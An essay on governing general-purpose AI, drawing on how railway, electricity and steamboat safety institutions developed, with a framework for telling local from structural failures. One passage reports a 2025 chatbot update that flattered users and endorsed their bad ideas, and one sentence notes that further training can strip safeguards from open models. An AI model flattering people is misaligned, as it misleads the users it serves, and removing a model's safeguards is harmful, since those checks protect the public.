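# Governing general-purpose AI: lessons from how railways, electricity and telecommunications acquired safety institutions, standards and liability rules

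## System technologies and how societies absorb them

Railways, electricity and telecommunications came into general use before any state had worked out how to govern them. Inspectors, technical standards, rules on who pays for accidents and price regulators followed, usually over several decades. General-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks and that firms build into many products) is now spreading while most of the institutions for governing it are new or missing. The people who must design them often look to the older cases for help. Whether they should depends first on whether AI is the same sort of technology.

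### General-purpose technologies

Economists call technologies of this breadth "general-purpose technologies", a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in a 1992 paper with three criteria. First, the technology is pervasive, meaning that many sectors, production processes and products use it. Second, it has great scope for technical improvement, so its cost keeps falling and its efficiency keeps rising. Third, it produces "innovational complementarities", meaning that the industries that adopt it develop their own inventions around it, which raises productivity across the economy.

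Electricity is the usual example. Households were slow to adopt it while candles and gas lamps lit their rooms well enough. Adoption sped up after manufacturers introduced the electric iron and other appliances, which gave people a new reason to want a supply.

Researchers do not agree on which technologies qualify. One author counted twenty-eight that have been given the label in the literature, and some lists go back to the domestication of livestock. The most frequently listed are the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and information technology. Railways and telecommunications do not fit the category neatly, since a railway is one application of steam power and the telephone network is one part of what became information technology. This matters less for governance, because inspectors and courts dealt with track, signals, timetables and companies rather than with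 steam power in the abstract.

### The WRR's "system technology"

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions, was interested in that wider arrangement. *Mission AI* (Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, 2023), the English edition of a report that the council gave the government in 2021, accepts that AI meets the three criteria but uses the term "system technology" instead of "general-purpose technology". Most writing on general-purpose technologies is about measuring their effect on economic growth, or about how many there have been and when each began. The council cared more about qualitative changes in how a society works. It meant "system" in two senses. A system technology is itself made up of many parts, as electricity needs generators and cables, and AI needs data and hardware.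 It also changes the systems around it, such as workplaces, cities and courts.

The WRR calls this process embedding, the long mutual adjustment between a society and a new technology. Cars perform badly in open country and very well on paved roads, so societies paved the roads, and pedestrians learned to keep to the pavement and use marked crossings. Early in the twentieth century many people expected the car to make cities cleaner by ridding them of horse dung. It did remove the dung, but much of the wider adjustment was impossible to foresee. For that reason the WRR does not draw up a fixed list of the public values that AI puts at risk, and instead describes five tasks that societies have faced with every system technology. It expects this work to take decades even now, though that may prove wrong for AI.

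Demystification, the first task, concerns public perception, because inflated hopes and inflated fears both draw attention to the wrong problems. Contextualisation means getting the technology to work outside the laboratory, which requires supporting technologies and new work habits. Barcode scanners appeared in the mid-1970s, but firms needed some thirty years of such changes to bring them into general use. Engagement means involving the people the technology affects. This matters because the first users tend to be large companies and governments, so the technology initially strengthens those who already have power. Regulation, in the WRR's broad sense, includes professional norms and technical standards as well as laws and their enforcement.

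The fifth task, positioning, concerns a country's dealings with other countries over trade and security. The WRR argues that attempts to keep a system technology within national borders tend to fail and often backfire. As evidence, it attributes a fall in the US share of the satellite component market, from 90 to 56 per cent between 1995 and 1999, to American export controls, but the strict law it cites dates only from 1999. Earlier restrictions may have caused some of the decline, but other factors may also have contributed.

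### Why the state's role grows

Most of what railways, electricity and telecommunications can teach falls under the fourth task, and so does the WRR's most consequential historical claim: government involvement increases as a technology becomes embedded. Sheikh and colleagues give several reasons. The effects become clearer with time. People come to depend on the technology and start to regard it as something close to a public utility. A few companies accumulate power over it, and the public gradually stops seeing them as benefactors. Governments tend to begin with flexible instruments, such as analogies with existing law or voluntary codes, and move to binding ones as they learn, while their attention shifts from acute problems to structural ones. (They also run into the Collingridge dilemma: rules are easiest to introduce when least is known about what they should contain.)

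Dutch road law is the council's best example. Legislators could not have drafted its later rules when the first cars appeared. The Netherlands introduced its first urban speed limit in 1957 and motorway limits in 1974. It made front seat belts compulsory in 1975, introduced regular roadworthiness tests in 1982, and made rear seat belts compulsory in 1992.

The WRR supports this claim with well-chosen historical examples, but it did not look for cases in which the state withdrew. In 1980, for example, the US Congress removed much of the price control that had applied to railways for nearly a century. The WRR itself notes that European governments, unlike the American one, were heavily involved in many of these technologies from the start. The claim therefore seems better supported for safety rules than for control of prices and ownership, and better supported for the United States than for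 Europe.

The council also argues that regulation and commercial success are not in conflict, and that seat belts, insurance and driving tests made cars both less dangerous and more popular. This is plausible, but nobody can observe how the car market would have developed without them. The book also describes a counter-example, Britain's nineteenth-century Red Flag Acts, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of any mechanical vehicle and so removed much of the benefit of owning one.

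### The three precedents in dates

The chronology below gives an early landmark of each kind. Most are British or American, and other countries' statutes probably include a few older ones. In it, gauge means the distance between the rails, and strict liability means that an injured person does not have to prove fault. A common carrier is a firm that the law requires to serve everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

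| | Railways | Electricity | Telecommunications |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1825, Stockton and Darlington line (Britain) | 1882, power stations in London and New York | 1839, telegraph on the Great Western Railway (Britain) |
| First major accidents | 1842, Versailles (France) | 1889, lineman's death (New York) | 1975, telephone exchange fire (New York) |
| First regulator | 1840, Board of Trade (Britain) | 1882, Board of Trade (Britain) | 1910, Interstate Commerce Commission (US) |
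| First binding technical rule | 1846, standard gauge (Britain) | 1897, National Electrical Code, where cities adopted it (US) | 1865, common telegraph code (European states) |
| First liability reform | 1838, strict liability (Prussia) | 1902, strict liability (Switzerland) | 1875, states disclaim liability for telegrams (international) |
| First rule on market power | 1854, ban on undue preference (Britain) | 1882, municipal right to buy out suppliers (Britain) | 1910, common-carrier duties (US) |

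The institutions do not appear in a fixed order. Prussia had a liability rule for railways before Britain had a railway inspector. A later technology could also be regulated by an institution set up for an earlier one. In Britain, the ministry that had inspected railways since 1840 became the regulator of electricity in the first year of public supply. Telecommunications got a regulator late partly because, in much of Europe, the state ran the telegraph itself and saw no need to regulate it from outside. Telecommunications accidents are also different, since the public mostly loses service.

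### General-purpose AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than a hundred experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. These systems produce text, images, video or computer code, and some, known as agents, carry out actions on a computer with limited human oversight.

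A general-purpose AI model learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules that engineers write line by line. It is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the connections between units have strengths called weights. During training, the developer runs very large quantities of data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. In a model for images, the early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, without anyone specifying either. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which picks out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that most affect a sentence's meaning. After this initial training, developers refine the model for particular uses, a stage called "post-training". They also get better answers by letting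 the model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it responds.

The evidence that AI is pervasive is strong but uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on the field, puts population-level adoption of generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) at close to 53 per cent within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems around the end of 2025, and thought adoption was probably still below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The weekly total has since passed a billion. The two sources must be measuring different things, since 700 million is less than a tenth of humanity, and the 53 per cent figure should not be read as regular use by half the world. Firms are adopting AI more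 slowly than individuals. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, found that the share of businesses using AI rose from about 7 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2025 in the member countries with data. Adoption by individual users and firms has run well ahead of diffusion through whole economies.

Improvement is the easiest criterion to satisfy. Bengio and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By late 2026, the best models often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

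The third criterion, further invention, takes longest to show. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology*, an OECD working paper of June 2025, concluded that generative AI appears to have all three characteristics, but warned that productivity gains may not come at once. According to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, a trade-press summary of the OECD's analysis, patents from 2000 to 2023 spanned more than twenty-one application areas, with 32,780 in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences, 5,473 in business solutions and 1,420 in banking and finance. Software, the field closest to AI itself, dominates these counts, and patents do not show whether anyone uses the inventions.

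Studies of particular jobs provide firmer evidence. A United Nations University (UNU) summary of the Stanford index lists productivity gains of roughly 14 to 15 per cent in customer support and 26 per cent in software development, with smaller gains in work that needs deeper reasoning. These gains do not yet amount to a measured rise in productivity across the economy, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) still call the effect on labour productivity uncertain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. They also explain why it matters to economists whether a technology is general-purpose. An ordinary innovation lifts productivity growth until its market is saturated and then the effect fades, whereas a general-purpose technology keeps renewing the effect through the inventions that follow.

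### What the WRR expected in 2021

In 2021 the WRR had little more than consultants' forecasts to offer on that third criterion, so its classification of AI is better supported now than it was then. Its judgments of what AI could do have held up less well. The book was adapted for foreign readers but not updated, so it describes the world before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It describes all existing AI as "narrow", meaning that each system handled a specific task, and machines that equalled human abilities as "far beyond the reach of current methods". The WRR concluded that the expectation that AI would make human work redundant on a massive scale "appears unfounded". In *Introduction*, the book's opening chapter, Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers (2023) also expected people to go on writing advisory reports and most journalism.

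The first of these judgments, that AI is "narrow", did not last. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems were passing professional licensing exams in law and medicine, writing working software from simple prompts and answering doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists. A single model can do all of this. The same systems still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

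AI's effect on employment is still uncertain. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. UNU reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has dropped by nearly 20 per cent since 2024, though this figure alone does not show how much of the drop is due to AI.

The five tasks still hold, because they depend on how widely a technology spreads, not on how clever it is. But the first task is complicated by the council's own record. It set out to correct exaggerated expectations, yet labelled as "myths" some that were on their way to coming true. A government that had followed its advice on this point would have prepared for the wrong technology.

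### Differences of context

The WRR warns that history does not simply repeat itself and names several ways the setting has changed. Britain developed the steam engine under a laissez-faire government. The car spread when Keynesian ideas guided economic policy and states expected to play an active role. AI emerged amid considerable resistance to strong state direction, although governments now have far more regulatory machinery than any Victorian ministry did.

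The public is better organised too. Most factory workers of the Industrial Revolution struggled to afford necessities and had little say. Workers today have better representation, and the press and campaign groups can quickly turn an accident into a political issue. Trajtenberg describes a "democratisation of expectations", in which people are less willing to bear the hardships of technological change and more likely to expect a share of the benefits. Scientists were poorly connected in the age of steam, but they can now press their views through academic organisations and codes of conduct.

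Markets have changed as much as politics since the railway age. In 1846 Parliament could fix a railway gauge for Britain without consulting anybody abroad. A government that writes rules for AI has to fit them around trade agreements, human rights law and international technical standards. But organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization and the engineers' association IEEE already exist, whereas people in the railway age had to build their own.

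One of the council's comparisons is out of date. In 2021 it thought innovation was more decentralised in AI than in biotechnology, where large laboratories employ most of the developers, and it expected this to affect researchers' ability to agree on universal standards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Stanford HAI describes investment as heavily concentrated in a few countries, companies and deals. Many people can still adapt models with published weights, but only a few firms, known as frontier developers, train the most capable current models. In that respect AI has come to resemble the American electrical industry of about 1900, which General Electric and Westinghouse dominated.

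## Deciding whether a failure is local or structural

The right precedent for governing AI depends on the kind of failure as much as on the technology. A local failure is harm that would not have happened had one part, product, site or person performed properly. For example, an inspector who finds a bad rivet in time can prevent a boiler from bursting. A structural failure is harm that would remain after any one part or actor had been corrected, because it comes from incentives, interdependence or concentrated control. If only one railway fitted safer couplers, its wagons still ran in trains with other companies' wagons that lacked them. Similarly, a blackout can spread through power stations that all work as designed, and a monopolist can overcharge even when all its equipment works.

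Choosing a precedent takes three steps: identifying the kind of failure, deciding at what level to act, and checking whether the conditions the old remedy depended on also hold for AI.

### The one-agent test

Writers on AI risk used to divide it into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when engineers specify the wrong objective. Misuse means using a working system for a bad purpose, such as faking a video of a politician. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objected that both categories tend to draw attention only to the last step in a causal chain, and so steer policy towards punishing the user or improving the engineer's work.

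Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead ask whether the level of risk would have stayed much the same if one agent had behaved differently. A failure is local if a more careful engineer or a better-intentioned user would have removed most of the risk, and structural if somebody else would soon have done the same thing. They compare structural failures to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

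Technology can change people's incentives. AI might help one state find another's hidden missile submarines. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself and every AI system worked correctly. Incentives can also shape technology. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Each side would then accept a risk of accidents that it would prefer to avoid.

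The remedy depends on whether incentives shape the technology or the technology changes incentives. In the first case, a regulator can target developers, for example by making them pay for accidents. In the second, the people who need restraining may never have built or bought an AI system.

### Railway timetables in 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as their historical example of technology changing incentives. By 1914 the continental powers planned to move their armies by rail on interlocking schedules, so they had to mobilise quickly and could hardly mobilise only in part. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause the war, because a government that waited while its neighbour mobilised might find itself defenceless. Germany's plan required it to attack France first, although the crisis had begun in the east.

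On this interpretation the failure was structural. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so better signalmen would have made no difference. A government that delayed on its own would have exposed itself without changing its neighbours' timetables. Only an agreement among the governments, not a railway inspectorate, might have dealt with that.

Historians dispute how much the railways mattered, and the result of the test depends on their wider disagreement about what caused the war. Fritz Fischer and others maintain that Germany deliberately sought war. If they are right, a different decision by one government would have removed much of the danger, and the timetables mainly affected how the fighting began. If the war was largely unplanned and several powers share responsibility for it, the structural reading is stronger. The test cannot settle a case whose causes are disputed,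 but it helps identify which of the disputed facts matters.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's "brittle" vision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to stop. Engineers had turned off its emergency braking, they wrote, because over-sensitive brakes would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. They used the crash to illustrate how incentives shape a technology.

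The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, later published a more complicated account. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its classification of her switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicyclist, and with each switch it stopped using its record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was concerned about false alarms and had programmed the system to wait one second before braking in such an emergency. After that, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking. The commentators who blamed the car's perception were partly right.

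The car also had a human operator, who was meant to take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the collision. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. Some months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per car to one. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

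The evidence of commercial pressure comes mainly from Business Insider, whose reporter spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. Leaders of the self-driving unit feared that Uber's new chief executive would close it and wanted to give him a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 the product team set a target of one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off emergency manoeuvres, on the grounds that sudden braking or swerving could endanger other drivers if the operator did not take over in time. The timing suggests that both commercial and safety motives played a part, but it does not show that the commercial one was decisive.

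Considered alone, this crash was a local failure in several ways. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or to hit her less hard. Uber afterwards made changes that needed no competitor's cooperation. It put a second operator back in each car, kept Volvo's braking system on, and changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only lessen the impact.

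The answer is different for the next crash. Uber regularly posted heavy losses, and Fortune (2018) reported that many observers believed its future depended on driverless cars. Waymo and General Motors were competing to develop them too. No federal rule required any of these companies to show that its tests were safe, and Arizona did not vet applications to test. The NTSB therefore recommended that the federal government require a safety assessment from every company testing such cars, and that Arizona have experts review each company's plans before issuing a permit. The one-agent test is more useful for a class of accidents than for a single accident, provided that we change one agent's behaviour and hold everyone else's incentives fixed.

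### A flattering chatbot

Sometimes it is still unclear whether a failure is local or structural. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its testers had thought the model's behaviour slightly off, but the company released the update because other evaluations and a trial with users looked good.

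This could be a local failure. One company gave too little weight to its own testers, and it could fix the problem by reversing the update and checking for flattery before the next release. But users tend to like being agreed with, so a developer that made its model blunter might lose customers to a competitor that did not. If flattery declines across the industry as each company improves its testing, the failure was probably local. If it keeps returning in models from companies that have all promised to remove it, competition is the more likely cause, and better testing at any one company will not be enough.

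### Objections to the distinction

Most accidents, like the Uber crash, have both local and structural causes. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accept this and treat structure as a perspective on risk instead of a category of risks. Since one can examine any risk this way, they think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how important incentives were in a given case, and how much changing them would help. Clarke later doubted whether even this vocabulary was useful. Things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and it is unclear what it means for one of these to be "mostly" responsible.

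Krueger (2023) criticized the older terms "accident" and "misuse" in a forum post about existential risk, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger argues that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests a villain. Krueger expects AI catastrophes to come mostly from ordinary people who knowingly accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit, and compares the problem to climate change.

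Several readers disagreed about the words "accident" and "structural". John Wentworth replied that engineers usually call something an accident when the risk was painfully obvious and nobody mitigated it. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though no person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some term for an AI system that does what its designers never intended, because newcomers often assume that only bad people pose a danger. Krueger agreed that Shah had a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful.

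Much of this argument is about connotations, but Shah's point has practical consequences because a structural cause does not remove anyone's responsibility. Lawyers grade blame from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. A company can be negligent even while responding to pressures that affect all its rivals. A court can then award damages against the company, and a legislature can change the pressures.

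A broader concept of structural risk brings the opposite difficulty. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into three categories. Antecedent structural causes come before the AI system, as when competition leads a company to release a model before testing it thoroughly. Antecedent AI system causes begin with the technology, as when an AI system reduces the expertise needed to design a biological weapon. In deleterious feedback loops, each side's response strengthens the other's. The paper's main example is the rivalry between the United States and China, in which American restrictions on chip exports created a black market and sped up China's own chip-making.

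The feedback loops are a useful addition because they explain how a competitor's response can undo a reform. But Kilian calls the classification "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. The examples range from the norms of open-source programmers to the effects of social media on elections, and the evidence offered for some of these election effects is that many people believe they exist. "Structural" therefore covers too much to help anyone choose between an inspectorate and a competition authority.

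The one-agent test keeps "structural" from being applied too broadly, provided that anyone who calls a failure structural has to name the incentive, dependency or concentration of control responsible and predict that the risk will remain even if any one actor's faults are corrected. If nobody can do this, starting with local remedies is reasonable. A failure with both local and structural causes may need two precedents, such as an accident investigator to find the faulty part and a rule that binds every competitor at once.

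### The level at which to act

The WRR's levels of regulation help with the second step, which is deciding where to intervene. The lowest level is the technology itself, including whether a system is reliable and whether people can understand its decisions. The next level is its use, which a government regulates when it forbids the authorities to give citizens a social score. The third level is structural effects, such as changes in employment or a public service's dependence on one supplier. The highest level is what the council calls the digital living environment, the whole arrangement of data, platforms and power within which people live. The council compares policy at this level with land-use planning.

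Dutch local government shows why the upper levels matter. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights observed that the companies selling AI systems to local authorities often made the design decisions. As a result, a few suppliers were deciding how to interpret national rules for many authorities. Each authority might be using its software lawfully, and a better contract in one town would not change the software in the others.

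Local failures usually belong to the two lower levels and structural failures to the upper two, but not always. For example, competition encouraged Uber and its rivals to take risks, but Arizona could have countered some of that pressure with a permit system, which is a rule about use.

### Regulating uses or the technology

Some writers think governments should regulate only the uses and effects of AI, as they supposedly did with electricity. Brian Williamson, a telecommunications consultant, argues this in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar case in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, as does The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025). Together, the three pieces rely on five premises.

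Britain's gauge law of 1846 regulated railway tracks, so Wheeler is wrong to write that governments regulated the rates and worker safety of railways but left the tracks and switches alone. Williamson makes the more careful claim that governments did not regulate steam or electricity but did regulate some applications, including rail safety. Even that does not fit electricity well. When badly installed wires threatened city dwellers with electrocution in the late nineteenth century, regulators made the private utilities responsible for the safety of the whole network, which carried current for every use.

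Whether a failure is local or structural also depends on how many products share its source. The Spectator Australia imagines a Department of Electricity, founded in 1900, with a single code for houses, aeroplanes, toys and toasters. It argues that such a department would have failed, and that building codes and product safety rules did the job better. The WRR mostly agrees. It notes that rules for driverless cars would not suit smart refrigerators, and in 2021 it thought a general AI regulator premature because nobody knew enough about the risks to define its principles. But it warns that focusing on particular sectors can lead governments to neglect general matters. That warning has more force now that many products share one underlying model. A fault in the model, like a fault at a power station, can affect all of them, and the regulator of one product cannot repair it.

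Williamson adds that regulators should wait. With steam and electricity, they held back until the dangers of specific applications became visible, and in the meantime the new technologies raised productivity and living standards. The WRR also favours starting with existing rules, as when the Dutch supreme court had to decide in 1921 whether electricity could be stolen even though it was not a tangible object. But it disagrees about how long regulators can wait, because change becomes expensive once people and firms have adapted to one design (the Collingridge dilemma). The council cites the internet as a warning, since governments held back and a handful of American companies drove the development of social media. Wheeler partly agrees, observing that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe and that governments no longer have that much time.

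A further premise is that rules should be neutral between technologies. A rule that applied only to AI would discourage people from using it even where it was safer than a human, so Williamson thinks a country worried about mass surveillance needs a law on surveillance rather than on AI. The WRR replies that neutral rules depend on a good understanding of the technologies they cover. Legislators can set a braking distance without specifying the type of brake because they know what brakes do. With a new technology, they may not know what to measure, and a rule that sounds neutral can have uneven effects. For example, a strict duty to explain decisions favours simple rule-based programs over more accurate systems that learn from data.

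The last premise is that a single agency will be too cautious. The Spectator Australia's example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which supervised all uses of atomic energy from 1946 until Congress abolished it in 1974. Many energy analysts blame the commission and its successor for the slow licensing of nuclear power stations. But the same article lists other causes, including serious accidents and public fear of nuclear war, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the agency caused. The article also describes the opposite mistake, when Congress suspended some taxes on internet commerce in 1998 to protect firms that would almost certainly have flourished anyway.

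The case for regulating uses is persuasive for local failures in particular products, but much weaker for faults in a shared model and for harm that builds up from many lawful uses. It also rests on assumptions about what AI can do. Wheeler wrote that research into human-like AI was not advancing as fast as feared, but that is no longer safe to assume. The Spectator Australia regards malevolent superintelligence as science fiction and jokingly admits that its argument would fail if machines did turn against humanity.

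### What the old remedies needed

Even a remedy aimed at the right kind of failure and the right level may not work for AI, because it may have relied on conditions that AI lacks. Five conditions are worth checking: visible failures, a stable design, a physical site to inspect, few owners and one jurisdiction. Few remedies need all five. For example, a court can award damages without visiting a site, but not if the victim never learns of the harm.

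Visible failures alert regulators to a problem and give the public a reason to demand action. The gradual effects of the systems that choose what people see on social media are much harder to notice than a road death. Kilian points out that nobody was watching for the systems' influence on voting or teenage suicide until they had become fairly sophisticated. Visibility depends partly on record-keeping. Investigators could reconstruct Herzberg's last seconds because Uber's car had logged its sensor data and filmed its operator. This suggests that AI regulators could create some of the visibility they need by requiring logs and incident reports.

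A stable design allows people to learn from experience. If a thousand locomotives have the same boiler, one explosion is a warning about the other 999. Uber's Volvos all ran the same driving software at the time of the crash, so the NTSB's findings applied to the whole fleet. But the software changed soon afterwards, and AI developers may alter a model many times during an investigation. They can also repair a flaw remotely, without a carmaker's expensive recall. Such frequent changes are mainly a problem for rules and certificates that describe a particular version.

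Inspectors have traditionally relied on a physical site. In Tempe they could measure the road, count the working street lights and examine the brakes. The city could also change the site, and it put rocks in place of a brick path that appeared to lead pedestrians across the central reservation. Officials can also close a site if its owner refuses to cooperate. They could enter the data centres where AI runs, but examining the machines would reveal little about how a model will behave, and somebody can run a copy of the model elsewhere.

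When there are few owners, a regulator knows whom to inspect and fine. The small number of frontier developers is therefore an advantage, even though it also gives those companies considerable power. That advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights. Kilian cites research showing that basic further training can remove all the safeguards from an open model, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies that other people already have.

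Having a single jurisdiction matters because companies can otherwise move to wherever the rules are weakest. After the Tempe crash, Fortune reported that Arizona had no plans to change its hands-off approach, and the NTSB found that the absence of federal rules had led some states to write their own. A state with strict rules could protect its own roads but could not stop a company from testing in a neighboring state. AI services cross national borders more easily than cars cross state lines, and a single service may be subject to several countries' laws at once, with one requiring what another forbids.

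## Inspecting the technology and investigating accidents

An inspectorate tries to catch local failures before they hurt anyone, and to learn from the ones it misses. Inspectors may examine new equipment before the public uses it, and some can delay its use. After an accident, the company notifies the inspectors, who get access to the site, the equipment and the staff. They investigate independently of the company, publish a report and recommend changes. Someone later checks whether the company has made the changes.

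### The British railway inspectorate

Parliament built this procedure in stages. The Railway Regulation Act of 1840 required companies to give the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, a month's notice before opening a line. The Board could appoint inspectors, who could enter any railway and examine its track, buildings, engines and carriages. The Act barred anyone who had been a railway director or held a paid railway post within the past year from serving as an inspector, and the Board appointed officers of the Royal Engineers, the army's engineering corps.

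From 1842, the Board could postpone the opening of a new line for up to a month if an inspector reported that it would be dangerous because the works were incomplete or the staff insufficient. The Board could repeat the order until the company fixed the problems. The order was binding only if the company received a copy of the inspector's report. Companies also had to notify the Board within forty-eight hours of any accident that seriously injured passengers.

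Inspectors made mistakes. In 1846 Charles Pasley passed a new bridge over the River Dee at Chester, and the following May one of its cast-iron girders broke under a train, killing five people. Other lines had bridges of similar design, so the government appointed a royal commission on the use of iron in railway structures. In 1849 Captain Lintorn Simmons, who had investigated the collapse, refused to pass a bridge of a new type at Torksey, on the River Trent. Prominent engineers complained that the state was interfering with their professional judgment, but the line did not open until April 1850.

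The inspectors had much less power once a line was open. On 25 August 1861 two trains collided in Clayton Tunnel, near Brighton, and 23 people died. Three trains had left Brighton within minutes of one another, a signal failed to return to danger, and two signalmen, one of them working a 24-hour shift, misunderstood each other's telegraph messages. The coroner's jury blamed the assistant stationmaster who had sent the trains out too close together, though a criminal court later acquitted him. Captain Henry Tyler, who investigated for the Board, recommended the block system, which keeps a train out of a section of track until the previous train has left it. The railway company objected that the system would take responsibility away from drivers and make accidents more likely, and Tyler had no power to overrule it.

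A railway inspector could publish his findings but could not order a company to act on them. His reports went to Parliament and the newspapers, and from 1871 inspectors could also summon witnesses and demand documents. Further acts in the 1870s made companies file regular returns on their signals and brakes, so the public could see which companies had fallen behind. The Board of Trade's officials saw some advantage in their lack of power, because they feared that if the state dictated equipment, a company could blame the state for the next accident. Most large companies adopted the block system during the 1870s and 1880s, though busier lines and the cost of compensating victims gave them other reasons to do so. Parliament forced the rest to follow in 1889 by making the system compulsory on passenger lines.

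### Accident reports in the United States

American railways had no national inspectorate of this kind. Congress first required them to report accidents directly to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, in 1901. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, a history published by the Federal Railroad Administration, writes that the law was too vague and gave the ICC too little authority. A 1910 law replaced it and required railways to report under oath every collision, derailment or other accident that caused injury or damage, and to state the causes. Railways that failed to report could be fined up to $100. The new law also let the ICC investigate serious accidents itself, subpoena witnesses and demand documents. Congress barred the use of the railways' reports in suits for damages, so a railway could admit a mistake without giving victims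 evidence against it.

Better reporting made the railways look more dangerous. Recorded injuries to employees rose by 129 per cent, from 75,006 in 1909 to 171,417 in 1913, and McDonald thinks this was partly because companies had not previously recorded many minor ones. Deaths, which are harder to overlook, rose by 42 per cent over the same years. Some of the increase in injuries was therefore probably real, but much of it came from better reporting. The first few years of AI incident reports will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

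Inspection worked particularly well on boilers. Congress introduced federal inspection of locomotive boilers in 1911 and extended it to related parts in 1915. Boiler accidents fell from 892 in 1915, which killed 86 people, to 83 in 1935, which killed 12. Railways had better engines by then and ran fewer trains during the Depression, but these changes are unlikely to explain the whole 91 per cent fall. Boilers are well suited to inspection because their design changes slowly and they usually show wear before they burst.

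Federal officials had no general authority over railway safety until 1970. Before then, an inspector who noticed a danger could only tell the railway about it, unless it involved a subject that Congress had specifically covered, such as boilers or brakes.

### The Steamboat Acts

Congress had already tried inspection on steamboats, and it took three acts to get a workable system. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded as it left Cincinnati, leaving about 150 of the 260 to 280 passengers dead or missing. That summer Congress passed an act requiring owners to have their boats inspected. Federal district judges appointed the inspectors, but judges knew little about boilers. The act rightly barred people with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving as inspectors, but this excluded most people who understood steamboats. It also required "suitable" lifeboats and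 safe boilers without defining these terms. Each inspector decided what they meant, so a boat that failed in one port might pass in another.

In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing a rival boat. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. Thirty-three days later Congress passed a much more detailed law. It listed the permitted boiler materials, required a pressure test with water, set the number of lifeboats, and introduced licences for pilots and engineers, but it did not forbid racing. Enforcement was now the weakness, because local officials still carried out the inspections and the regional supervisors above them had no chief who could make them apply the rules uniformly.

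The steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis in April 1865, killing more than 1,700 people by common estimates. It had a legal capacity of 376 but was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. One of its boilers had been poorly repaired, which the existing rules should have prevented. More detailed rules would not have helped much, because officials had not enforced the ones they had. In 1871 Congress set up a central Steamboat Inspection Service with uniform qualifications for inspectors and the power to write rules, investigate accidents and limit the number of passengers.

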